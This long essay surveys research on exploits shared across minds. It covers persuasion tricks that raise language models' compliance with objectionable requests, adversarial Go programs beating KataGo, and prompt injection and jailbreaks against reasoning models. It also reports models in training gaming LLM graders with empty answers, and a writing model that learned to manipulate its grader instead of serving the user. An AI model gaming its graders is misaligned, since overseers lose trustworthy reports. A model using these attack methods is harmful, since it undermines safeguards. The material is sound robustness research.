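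Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar in political conversations. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the more claims a persuader made, the more opinions moved. When the researchers limited AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked to persuasion. People could barely tell which partners had made more false claims. The correlation between a partner's share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the partner had made things up was only 0.05.

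These results are correlations, except for the one from limiting message length, which changed more than the number of claims. *Just the Facts* also found no detectable loss of persuasiveness when shorter replies cut the number of claims by about a third. Still, the results suggest a weakness much like image classifiers' reliance on fragile patterns. In ordinary conversation, someone who can produce many specific facts probably knows the subject, so trusting them is reasonable. A persuader who can invent facts quickly can also offer many specific claims, but the number of claims no longer indicates that they are true. By the definition used for models, this is an exploit if the claims would have persuaded the person equally well whether or not they were true.

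So the same conversation can use a shared weakness or a shared strength, depending on whether the claims are true, and we can't tell which from how much people's opinions change. This is even harder with political opinions, because they often depend on values as well as facts, and there may be no correct answer to compare them with.

### Human persuasion techniques also work on language models

If people share weaknesses in judgement, language models that learned from their writing might share them too. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, which include authority, prior commitment and shared identity. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to do things it would normally refuse, using a persuasion technique in some requests and similar wording without one in others. The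 techniques raised compliance from about 33% to 72%.

A larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), used 126,000 conversations with three newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Each of the seven principles increased compliance on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The gain was smaller than in the first study, which used an older model and an easier request.

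The models seem to share this weakness, although the size of the effect is specific to the test. The researchers chose requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes granted, where a small influence can make the most difference. The results also varied with the wording, so they can't show which principles are strongest.

It's less clear that models and people share the *same* weakness. Meincke and colleagues didn't give the same messages to people, and a technique can work on both for different reasons. For example, one technique was to get the model to answer an easier request before making the harder one. A person might agree to the harder request to appear consistent, while a language model may be continuing the pattern of a conversation in which the last request got a full answer.

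Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learned these responses from human text, in which people often defer to experts and favour members of their own group, and from training that rewarded being agreeable. If they are right, the overlap comes from common data and shows that a weakness can pass from people to machines that learn from their writing. It gives little reason to expect the same weakness in a mind that learned from something else.

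## Does superhuman skill remove shared exploits?

Many of the weaknesses described so far might come from a lack of skill. A better image classifier, or a person who judged arguments better, might be harder to fool. The board game Go is a good test of this idea because programs play it far better than any person and every game has a clear winner.

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

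KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself, though its developers added some human knowledge, such as hand-designed inputs and a few chosen starting positions. Its neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. Training adjusts the network so that its suggested moves match the ones the search favoured and its estimates match the result of the game.

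### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo:

1. Start with a small network with random weights.
2. Let it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, beginning with an early version that doesn't search and moving on to stronger ones as it starts to win.
3. When the adversary searches, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. (The researchers could run this network on any position, but the attack made no use of its weights.)
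4. Train only on the adversary's moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.

An early adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary. The table shows the new adversary's results against KataGo without that rule.

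| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that with more than 128 visits per move it plays better than any person. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

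The adversary is bad at Go. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked as a novice, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is good evidence that the adversary wins through an exploit, because a program that had become better at Go would beat amateurs too.

### How the trap works

The adversary starts by placing a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from the outside. It then fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures it, which usually decides the game.

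Until late in this process, KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it or some of those outside, and even a player with only a few months' experience might find the right move. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suspects that the network works out whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would return to where it started, so the network might count the same empty points repeatedly and rate the ring as very safe however few were left. Wang and colleagues found some support for this by changing a stone or two to break the ring. The best move and the likely winner stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo gave drastically different evaluations.

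### Other programs fall for it too

Wang and colleagues tried the adversary, with no further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, and imprecise because they rest on only 13 wins, but a novice should practically never beat either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

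A person using the same strategy did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the trap against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

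Pelrine could adapt the trap to each opponent, whereas the adversary kept playing as if it faced KataGo. The programs share a weakness to a strategy rather than to one fixed input, as in the games where a network steered people's choices. The adversary's low success rates therefore understate how much the programs have in common.

A later adversary is another example of this. It won by getting a 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and it never beat a 2022 version, even when that version hardly searched. Yet Wu found that older versions also misjudged the positions this adversary set up. These versions evidently had the same weakness, but the adversary couldn't steer them into those positions.

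Programs that learn mainly from their own games can share an exploit even though they don't need human writing, photographs or labels. This suggests that a common task and training method can be enough to produce a shared weakness. But Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo are far from independent tests, because they all use convolutional networks and follow the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program. FineArt is closed, so outsiders can't be sure how it learned.

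### Changing the network design

The convolutional network was the obvious possible cause, since it builds its representation of the board from small patches. A reader raised this possibility in response to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, and Wu suggested that such networks might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this by training a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from games against itself and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary still beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

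Breaking a ring affected the transformer much as it had affected KataGo. In one position on a small board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%.

This is better evidence than the wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, because the transformer had neither KataGo's weights nor its training games, though it did use KataGo's input features and output layers. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably AlphaZero-style self-play or deep learning in general. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research organization FAR.AI, adds that the dynamics of Go could contribute. But the game can't be the whole explanation, since people also learn Go and easily defend against the trap.

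### Average skill and worst-case reliability

Let $W(o)$ be the chance that a program beats opponent $o$. Its average skill is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}[W(o)],$$

where $D$ is the mix of opponents it usually meets. Its worst-case reliability is

$$\min_{o \in O} W(o),$$

where $O$ contains every opponent that someone could realistically build. Suppose a program beats ordinary opponents 99% of the time and an adversary 3% of the time. If one opponent in 10,000 is the adversary, the program's average is still 98.99%, so even a very careful measurement of average skill would probably miss the problem. Once people know about the exploit, however, they can use it in every game.

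Each player in self-play is always looking for a way to beat the other, but this weakness can survive because in practice the program meets only opponents with its own blind spots. If neither side can tell that a ring is in danger, neither has much reason to build or attack one, and the program rarely loses because of the mistake. Idealized versions of self-play do provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

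Greater skill can even make a model more vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues found that the transformer and a small convolutional network both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger during training. Wang and colleagues noticed that an early, weak version of KataGo often escaped one of the adversary's first traps. They suspect that it was making many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save it. A stronger player makes fewer of these moves and so loses this accidental protection.

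Tseng and colleagues also propose calling a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill who took over would consistently and intentionally do much better. None of the Go programs they tested met this standard, because an amateur could stop the attacks almost every time.

### Defences, and the attacks that beat them

Wu began training KataGo against the trap in December 2022. About 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from ring positions he had chosen by hand. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but adversaries with further training beat it again.

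Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough version, starting from a 2022 KataGo network. In each of nine rounds, they trained the program against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved program. The table shows the best new attack on each defended program when the program used 65,536 search visits per move.

| Defence | Adversary's wins (%) | Adversary's training compute as a share of the program's (%) |
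|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 version | 35 | 11 |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 version | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42 | 26 |
| Vision transformer | 78 | 467 |

The last figure is high mainly because the transformer was trained far less than KataGo, and the adversary's total includes all the training of the original version.

All four attacks still use a ring, but they vary its size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. To a person, these are minor variations, and anyone who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all. The programs learned to handle the variations they had seen but didn't learn the general idea. In the nine-round experiment, the program soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary in training, yet the final adversary still found a version that worked.

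The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the nine-round program, without using any of the adversaries from the later rounds. These new adversaries won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only about 5% at 4,096. More rounds might have helped, but the main obstacle was that finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

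Attacks also transferred between defended programs, mostly in one direction. The final adversary from the nine rounds won 66% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 256 visits, while an adversary built on that version won only 5% against the nine-round program. This resembles the finding that adversarially trained image classifiers are better sources of transferable attacks, though both Go programs came from KataGo's training.

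No comparable test of a 2026 version of KataGo seems to have been published. Its training has continued, and it now supports transformers, so the win rates above may be out of date. The transformer results give little reason to think a new design alone would fix the problem. Tseng and colleagues mention a hybrid of the two designs that resisted the trap better than a convolutional network of similar size but still misjudged some rings.

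### Is Go too narrow to count?

A Go program is trained only on Go, so its failures may not generalize to minds with broader knowledge. It has no examples of rings from outside the game, and nobody can explain the trap to it. But Go's narrowness should also make the program easier to defend, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass, the goal is clear, and training consists entirely of games against an opponent trying to win. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

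Earlier work also found strategies that beat simulated wrestlers and other humanoid players trained by self-play, although those players were below human level. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which AI agents fail when playing with or against others, whatever the agents' design. Other training methods aim more directly at play that no opponent can exploit, and have produced programs that beat professional poker players. Both Go teams suggest that such methods could be more robust, but neither tested them on Go.

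One clear counterexample refutes the claim that superhuman average skill guarantees worst-case reliability, but it doesn't show that every highly skilled mind has an exploit this severe, or that two such minds that learned in different ways would share one.

These programs also reflect to some extent. KataGo checks its first impression by searching ahead, somewhat as a language model can spend longer reasoning before it answers. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the search judges the positions it reaches with the same network, so it may not correct a mistake about the ring until it looks far enough ahead to see the capture. Adversaries trained against deeper search set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits,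 it didn't find a saving move even with a billion.

KataGo can't learn from a defeat during a match. The researchers froze its network, so it could lose a thousand games in the same way without changing how it played. A person who had lost two large rings would probably start to watch for a third. Retraining is the closest thing KataGo has to this, and it taught the program to avoid particular traps but not to recognize what they had in common. A mind that could work that out from a few losses, as amateurs can from a short explanation, might block the whole family of attacks at once.

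## Does longer reasoning protect against shared exploits?

KataGo avoids some mistakes when it searches further before a move, and many language models can now do something similar. A language model writes one token at a time, with a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. A reasoning model writes out its working, often hidden from the user, before it answers. Each token of the working becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can split a problem into steps, try a second method or return to a step that looks wrong. Its parameters don't change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists longer working as one of several ways to use more computation on an answer, along with producing several answers, searching further and adding rounds of verification.

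Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to recognize that part of its input is irrelevant or hostile. It can also do harm, because a model that takes an irrelevant detail seriously in one step may rely on it in later steps.

A simplified calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a model on the right track has a chance $a$ of going wrong at each step, and a model that has gone wrong has a chance $b$ of recovering. If its first impression is wrong with probability $e_0$, then after $n$ steps it is wrong with probability

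$$e_n = e^* + (e_0 - e^*)(1-a-b)^n, \qquad e^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With $a$ at 2% and $b$ at 18%, the error rate approaches 10% wherever it starts. Ten steps of reasoning reduce an initial error rate of 50% to 14%, but raise an initial rate of 1% to 9%. Whether reasoning helps therefore depends partly on how accurate the model's first impression was.

### Attacks that fail when a model reasons for longer

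In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, while varying how long the models reasoned. They didn't train the models against the attacks. The main tasks were:

- **Mathematics.** The prompt included a passage written by the attacker, which the model had instructions to ignore. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, or to give the correct answer plus one or times seven.
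- **Web pages.** The model answered a factual question from a page in which the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word.
- **Clear rules.** The attacker tried to make the model break a rule that left little room for interpretation.
- **Harmful requests.** The attacker tried to get information that the model should refuse to give.

On the first three tasks, longer reasoning generally made attacks less successful, and in many settings the success rate fell to almost zero. In one transcript, the attacker had filled the prompt with multiplication problems that all had the answer 42. The model considered following the pattern, reasoned that it had been told to ignore that passage, and multiplied the numbers correctly. There were exceptions at very low levels of reasoning. When the attacker wanted the model to output the correct answer times seven, a little more reasoning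 at first made the attack more successful, apparently because the model needed the extra reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions.

For harmful requests, longer reasoning helped against a collection of known jailbreaks. But another AI program that could keep rewording a request succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. The program often removed any sign of harmful intent, leaving a request for information that the rules arguably allowed. If the rules do allow it, answering isn't a mistake that more reasoning could correct.

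Forty people tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers tried the successful prompts at the other levels, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% to 21% of the time at the top three. This amounts to a transfer test between copies of one model that differ only in how long they reason. More reasoning removed some of the shared exploits, but the benefit levelled off by the third level.

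One test used images that had been altered to fool Google's Bard and had also fooled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time. A version of OpenAI's o1 that accepts images classified these altered images more accurately when it reasoned for longer. It also improved on the unaltered images, so part of the gain may be unrelated to resisting attacks.

An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini cut its reasoning short, which left it more vulnerable to other attacks. They also found that, at all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on cases with reasoning of typical length. Some of those cases may have been harder, but the researchers also describe models getting stuck in unproductive loops.

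Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. The effect reversed when the intermediate reasoning was accessible, presumably because harmful content has more places to appear in longer reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helped most in models that were already fairly robust. If that holds generally, longer reasoning adds to other defences but is a poor substitute for them.

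### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

In the mathematics tests by Zaremba and colleagues, the prompt marked the attacker's text and told the model to ignore it. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, gave models no such help. They looked for irrelevant text that would make a model get a mathematics problem wrong:

1. Take 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3, a model without a reasoning stage, answers correctly.
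2. Have another language model add text to each problem, revising it up to 20 times, until V3 gets the problem wrong.
3. Try the successful versions on DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons before it answers.
4. Check by hand that the added text hasn't changed the problem.

The second step produced 574 successful attacks on V3. R1 gave wrong answers to 114 of these, or about 20%. But in the manual check, only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, and R1 was actually wrong on about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 real errors, a transfer rate closer to 10%.

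Rajeev and colleagues then picked three sentences that didn't depend on the problem: general advice about money, a fact about cats, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. They added each sentence to 225 other problems. They report that R1's error rate tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%, when they counted a problem as failed if any of the three sentences caused an error.

That comparison gives the attacker three chances, much as collecting eight responses per prompt did in the jailbreak tests on PaLM 2. At R1's normal error rate, three independent attempts would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time without any attack. Real errors tend to cluster on hard problems, so the true figure would be lower, but the combined result is still weak evidence. The single-sentence results are more informative. The suggestive question doubled R1's error rate and the financial advice multiplied it by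 1.7, while the fact about cats seems to have made no difference. R1 made few errors to begin with, so even doubling the rate means errors on only a handful more problems.

The models were also related. Rajeev and colleagues chose V3 as the source because it shared R1's lineage, and their other main target was trained on R1's outputs. For OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, they report only that the sentences led to longer responses. With o1, 26.4% of responses grew to more than 1.5 times their original length, though response lengths also vary from run to run without an attack. The experiment therefore shows that a weakness can survive the addition of a reasoning stage, but it provides little evidence about whether unrelated models share it.

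### Tests on a wider range of models

In a larger experiment covering more lineages, Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems. The models saw each problem with and without an added passage of about 37 words that looked relevant but didn't change the correct answer. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models and rose by only 0.2 points for the other.

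Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models that can't reason, but the two groups also differ in many other ways. Akimitsu also asked every model each question with and without a request for a full explanation. The request raised accuracy by about six points but did not detectably reduce the accuracy lost to the irrelevant passage. Models also rated the altered problems as easier, so their difficulty ratings were no use as a warning.

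This result is better evidence of a shared weakness than the result from the three sentences tested on R1, because every model received the same passages and no one had optimized them against a particular model. The evidence would be even stronger if it showed that the models gave the same wrong answers. People might also lose accuracy on these problems, since working out which details matter is part of solving them.

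Other results suggest that reasoning helps somewhat. *DAGGER* (2026) found that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points when mathematics problems included distracting details, while some standard models lost up to 41. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 sets of tasks after adding random documents, unrelated conversations or misleading passages written to resemble the question. Average scores fell by 8% to 81%. The 81% comes from a kind of average that a single very low score can drag down, but an ordinary average of the same model's scores still falls by about 45%.

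### When longer reasoning makes the answer worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compared each model with itself at different lengths of reasoning. In one task, a model read that it had, say, an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statistics or computer code, and then had to say how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning. When the researchers asked for long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the statistics and about 80% with the code. The calculation above predicts this pattern for a model whose first impression is very good.

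The researchers also let models choose how long to reason, collected five responses to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% on its shortest responses and 30% on its longest. The extra length may be a result of the errors rather than their cause. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) relays the suggestion that a model that starts well finishes quickly, while one that starts badly keeps writing as it tries to recover. It also describes cases in which a model reached the right answer, then abandoned it and reasoned at greater length to a wrong one.

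OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted the irrelevant statistics that distracted Claude, but it did badly when a trivial question resembled a famous paradox. It tended to apply the paradox's complicated solution instead of answering the question. Adding more irrelevant text improved its accuracy, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognize. Claude Opus 4 and R1 made the same kind of mistake. These paradoxes were presumably in all three models' training data, so longer reasoning may have given the models more opportunity to apply the same learned solutions.

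Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find cases where reasoning does harm, so the results can't show how common such cases are. On standard sets of arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer.

### Graders that accept empty answers

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and train the model being graded to earn higher grades. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model in training stopped solving problems and began producing very short responses with no real content. Its grader kept marking them correct, even though the grader had the right answer to compare them with.

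The researchers collected ten such responses and tested them on graders from several companies, using five sets of questions. The table shows how often some graders accepted an empty answer as correct.

| Grader | Average (%) | Worst combination of response and question set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
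| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

This is one of the clearest examples of a shared exploit in language models. The same few inputs worked on models from four companies, and the graders were clearly wrong because the responses contained no answer. But the rates vary enormously, and o1, a reasoning model, had the lowest average in this group.

Zhao and colleagues also had two Qwen graders reason step by step five times and take a majority vote. The larger grader's average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the smaller one's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Because they introduced reasoning and voting together, the separate effect of each is unclear. Voting alone could raise or lower the rate. If the five votes are independent, a grader that accepts an empty answer 70% of the time would accept it 84% of the time by majority vote, while a 30% rate would fall to 16%.

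A later experiment shows that a grader's reasoning can even help an attacker find exploits that transfer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small models to write answers that a grader would score highly. The graders had learned from the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI. Models trained with a non-reasoning grader learned to exploit it, but their exploits didn't work on gpt-oss-120b, which gave their answers increasingly low scores. When the grader reasoned, the answers got high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well.

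The researchers read the answers behind this apparent success and found that the writing model they examined most closely had learned to manipulate the grader instead of doing what the user asked. Its answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred them to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. Warning gpt-oss-120b about the trick in its instructions didn't help.

The reasoning grader may have resisted the easier exploits, so the writing model had to find one that also worked on stronger graders. Attacks found on adversarially trained image classifiers seem to transfer better for a similar reason. But lineage also played a large part, because the reasoning graders had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning graders without that step, exploits found on them no longer fooled gpt-oss-120b.

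### Do people make fewer mistakes when they stop to think?

Bago, Rand and Pennycook tested this in *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (2020) by showing 1,635 people true and false headlines. One group first judged each headline under time pressure while holding a pattern in memory, then saw it again and reconsidered with no time limit. They believed false headlines less after reconsidering, while their belief in true headlines didn't change. A comparison group that gave only one unhurried answer also believed false headlines less than the first group did in its rushed judgements.

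The improvement didn't depend on whether a headline suited a person's politics. This counts against the theory that people use extra thought mainly to defend what their side already believes. But nobody had optimized these headlines to fool careful readers. If a false claim were designed to survive scrutiny, with invented evidence to answer every obvious objection, people might believe it more after thinking longer.

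Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic found a less encouraging result in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), although they studied skill rather than time. They gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of those who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but the cream seems to work because 223 is the largest number in the table.

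People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a gun control law on crime. In that version, being good with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics, so the liberals and conservatives who were best with numbers disagreed most. One explanation is that people accept a convenient first impression but check an inconvenient one, and only those who are good with numbers can check it successfully.

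Replications have had mixed results. Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication and did not find that numeracy increased political bias. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. It now seems doubtful that numeracy generally makes political bias worse. But these results don't show that numeracy removes the bias, because that would require numerate people to be less biased than others.

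### Time, skill, outside checks and changes of method

Most of these experiments with language models vary only how long a model reasons. More time lets the model apply rules it already has, so it helps most when a sound rule takes several steps to apply, as when the prompt includes an instruction to ignore a particular passage.

A more capable model can be just as easy to fool, even when longer reasoning would help. Zhao and colleagues found that a Qwen grader with 72 billion parameters accepted empty answers about five times as often as one with 7 billion, although the two agreed with human graders at similar rates on ordinary answers. Training against the weakness worked much better. The researchers added 20,000 empty answers, marked as wrong, to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter grader. It then accepted only 0.1% of empty answers on average, including kinds it hadn't seen in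 training, and its grades still agreed closely with people's. This suggests that a shared weakness can be fairly easy to remove once someone has found it.

An outside check brings in information that the original reasoning lacked. When Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4 rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this. Five votes from one grader are a much weaker check, because the same parameters produce all five.

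None of these experiments tested whether a model could find a fault in its own way of reasoning and correct it permanently. A model might work out halfway through a problem that an irrelevant sentence had misled it, but its parameters would stay the same, so it would start the next problem with the same weakness unless someone saved the lesson. The researchers, rather than the graders, noticed the failed training run, identified the cause, chose the counterexamples and did the retraining.

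## Would the findings hold for reasoners who examine their own values?

Unlike the language models in those experiments, a reflective reasoner can ask why a trick worked on it and change its methods so that the same trick fails next time. It can also examine its values and drop one that it holds for a bad reason. People do this to some extent, and a more capable mind might do it far better, so reflection might remove the exploits that minds share. But the methods a mind uses to reflect could have exploits of their own.

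The argument that reflection won't be enough runs as follows:

1. Minds that learned what they know have exploits.
2. Minds that formed in similar ways share some of them.
3. A mind reflects with the same learned faculties that it uses for everything else.
4. So some inputs can mislead reflection itself, and some of those will lead many similarly formed minds to the same mistake.

AI safety researchers have argued for parts of this since at least 2016. Some note that machine-learning systems do badly on adversarial examples and in situations unlike those they learned from, and see no reason to think that human values are exempt. If they aren't, even an AI that sincerely tried to help people could harm them by accident. It might put them in situations so new that their values gave more or less random answers. It might also produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive while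 trying to work out what people most want.

Others worry that a model trained to imitate people, or to win their approval, would inherit their weaknesses. They expect human judgement to go badly wrong on many inputs, and a system that searches hard for whatever people approve of will tend to find those inputs.

Both arguments are analogies that no experiments on human values support, and neither implies that one input would mislead everyone. That further claim depends on the evidence that attacks transfer between models.

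A shared origin could also distort values without any attacker. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that undermines them. If people hold a value because it helped their ancestors leave descendants, and would hold it whether or not it was right, then the fact that nearly everyone holds it is weak evidence in its favour. This would be a weakness that people share through descent, much as related models share weights, but it isn't an exploit because no particular input causes it.

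### How well does each step hold up?

Researchers have plenty of evidence of exploits in image classifiers, language models and Go programs, though some searches for universal jailbreaks in leading models have failed. They have much less evidence that human values can be exploited. The experiments on people changed what they saw in a picture, which square they chose or how far they agreed with a policy, and the political changes had mostly faded in the cases where researchers followed up. Adopting a new value after thinking it over would be a different kind of change, and probably harder to produce.

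Much also depends on how common the bad inputs are. People might behave sensibly in almost all situations, with rare flaws like the bugs in well-tested software, or they might behave sensibly only in familiar situations and badly in almost all others. Image classifiers make the second possibility look plausible, because they fail on inputs that hardly differ from their training data. But human reasoning has coped with environments very different from those it evolved in, so the comparison may be too pessimistic about people. The security risk also depends on how hard bad inputs are to find, and it is small if finding one would take longer than any attacker has.

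There is good evidence that similar minds share exploits, but how much they share ranges from almost nothing to almost everything. Reflection could increase or decrease that amount. Two people who start out alike but spend years thinking about different questions may correct different weaknesses. Or reflection might first remove the weaknesses unique to each person and leave the ones they share, as adversarial training seems to do in classifiers.

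A simplified calculation shows why it matters whether reflection uses the same faculties. Suppose a share $s$ of bad arguments exploit a fault in the faculty that does the checking, so they pass however often the reasoner re-examines them. Each of the others passes any one examination with probability $q$, independently. After $k$ examinations, the reasoner still accepts a share

$$s + (1-s)\,q^k$$

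of the bad arguments. With $s$ at 5% and $q$ at 30%, one examination lets through 33.5% of them and three let through 7.6%, but no number of examinations gets the share below 5%. That would be an excellent record against arguments that someone made in good faith. An attacker who discards every argument that fails re-examination, however, keeps only the 5%.

People can lower $s$ by checking one faculty against another. When a conclusion seems to follow but feels wrong, the conflict between reasoning and intuition is a warning, though not a reliable one, since wishful thinking can push both in the same direction. For some questions people can also use checks that don't depend on anyone's judgement, such as a measurement or a computer-checked proof, but few such checks exist for values.

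### Judging a change of values

Researchers can tell that an attack on an image classifier has worked because the photograph still shows a pig when the classifier labels it as something else. There is no agreed label for a change of values. Suppose an argument turns someone who cares about strangers into someone who cares only about themselves. The change is a disaster by their old values, but by their new values they will sincerely call it an improvement. Judging every change by the old values would rule out all moral growth, while judging by the new ones would approve every successful manipulation.

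Some philosophers think that what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value under ideal conditions, such as full information and unlimited time to reflect. This could supply the missing label, but there are many ways to idealize a person, and they can give different answers. Someone might end up with different values depending on the order in which they read the same books or had the same experiences. A mind with full information might also be so unlike the original person that it's unclear why its preferences should determine what is valuable for that person.

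Critics of the view give the example of a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, but see it as a revelation after reading it. The answer depends on whether the ideal conditions include reading the novel, and the facts don't settle whether they should.

Letting people choose their own ideal conditions for reflection doesn't solve the problem. Their present preferences about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. Asking what they would choose once idealized is circular, because successful brainwashing can also make people approve of having been brainwashed.

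A person's values could be mistaken even if they are the only standard for that person. Some people disagree, and might argue that considered values are safe if people can recognize the situations in which their values misfire, and that otherwise nobody will ever identify the error. But someone may recognize an error only years later or with help from others, having already acted on it. Different ways of idealizing a person may also agree on a good deal. If nearly all of them led someone to reject a value, that would be a reason to suspect whatever had persuaded that person of it.

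### When a feeling of understanding ends the search

A reasoner also has to decide when it has reflected enough. Nguyen, in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), suggests that because people don't have time to investigate everything, they often treat confusion as a signal to keep thinking and a sense of clarity as a signal to stop. This is useful because things often feel clear when we understand them. But someone who can make people feel that clarity without understanding can get them to stop before they find the flaws.

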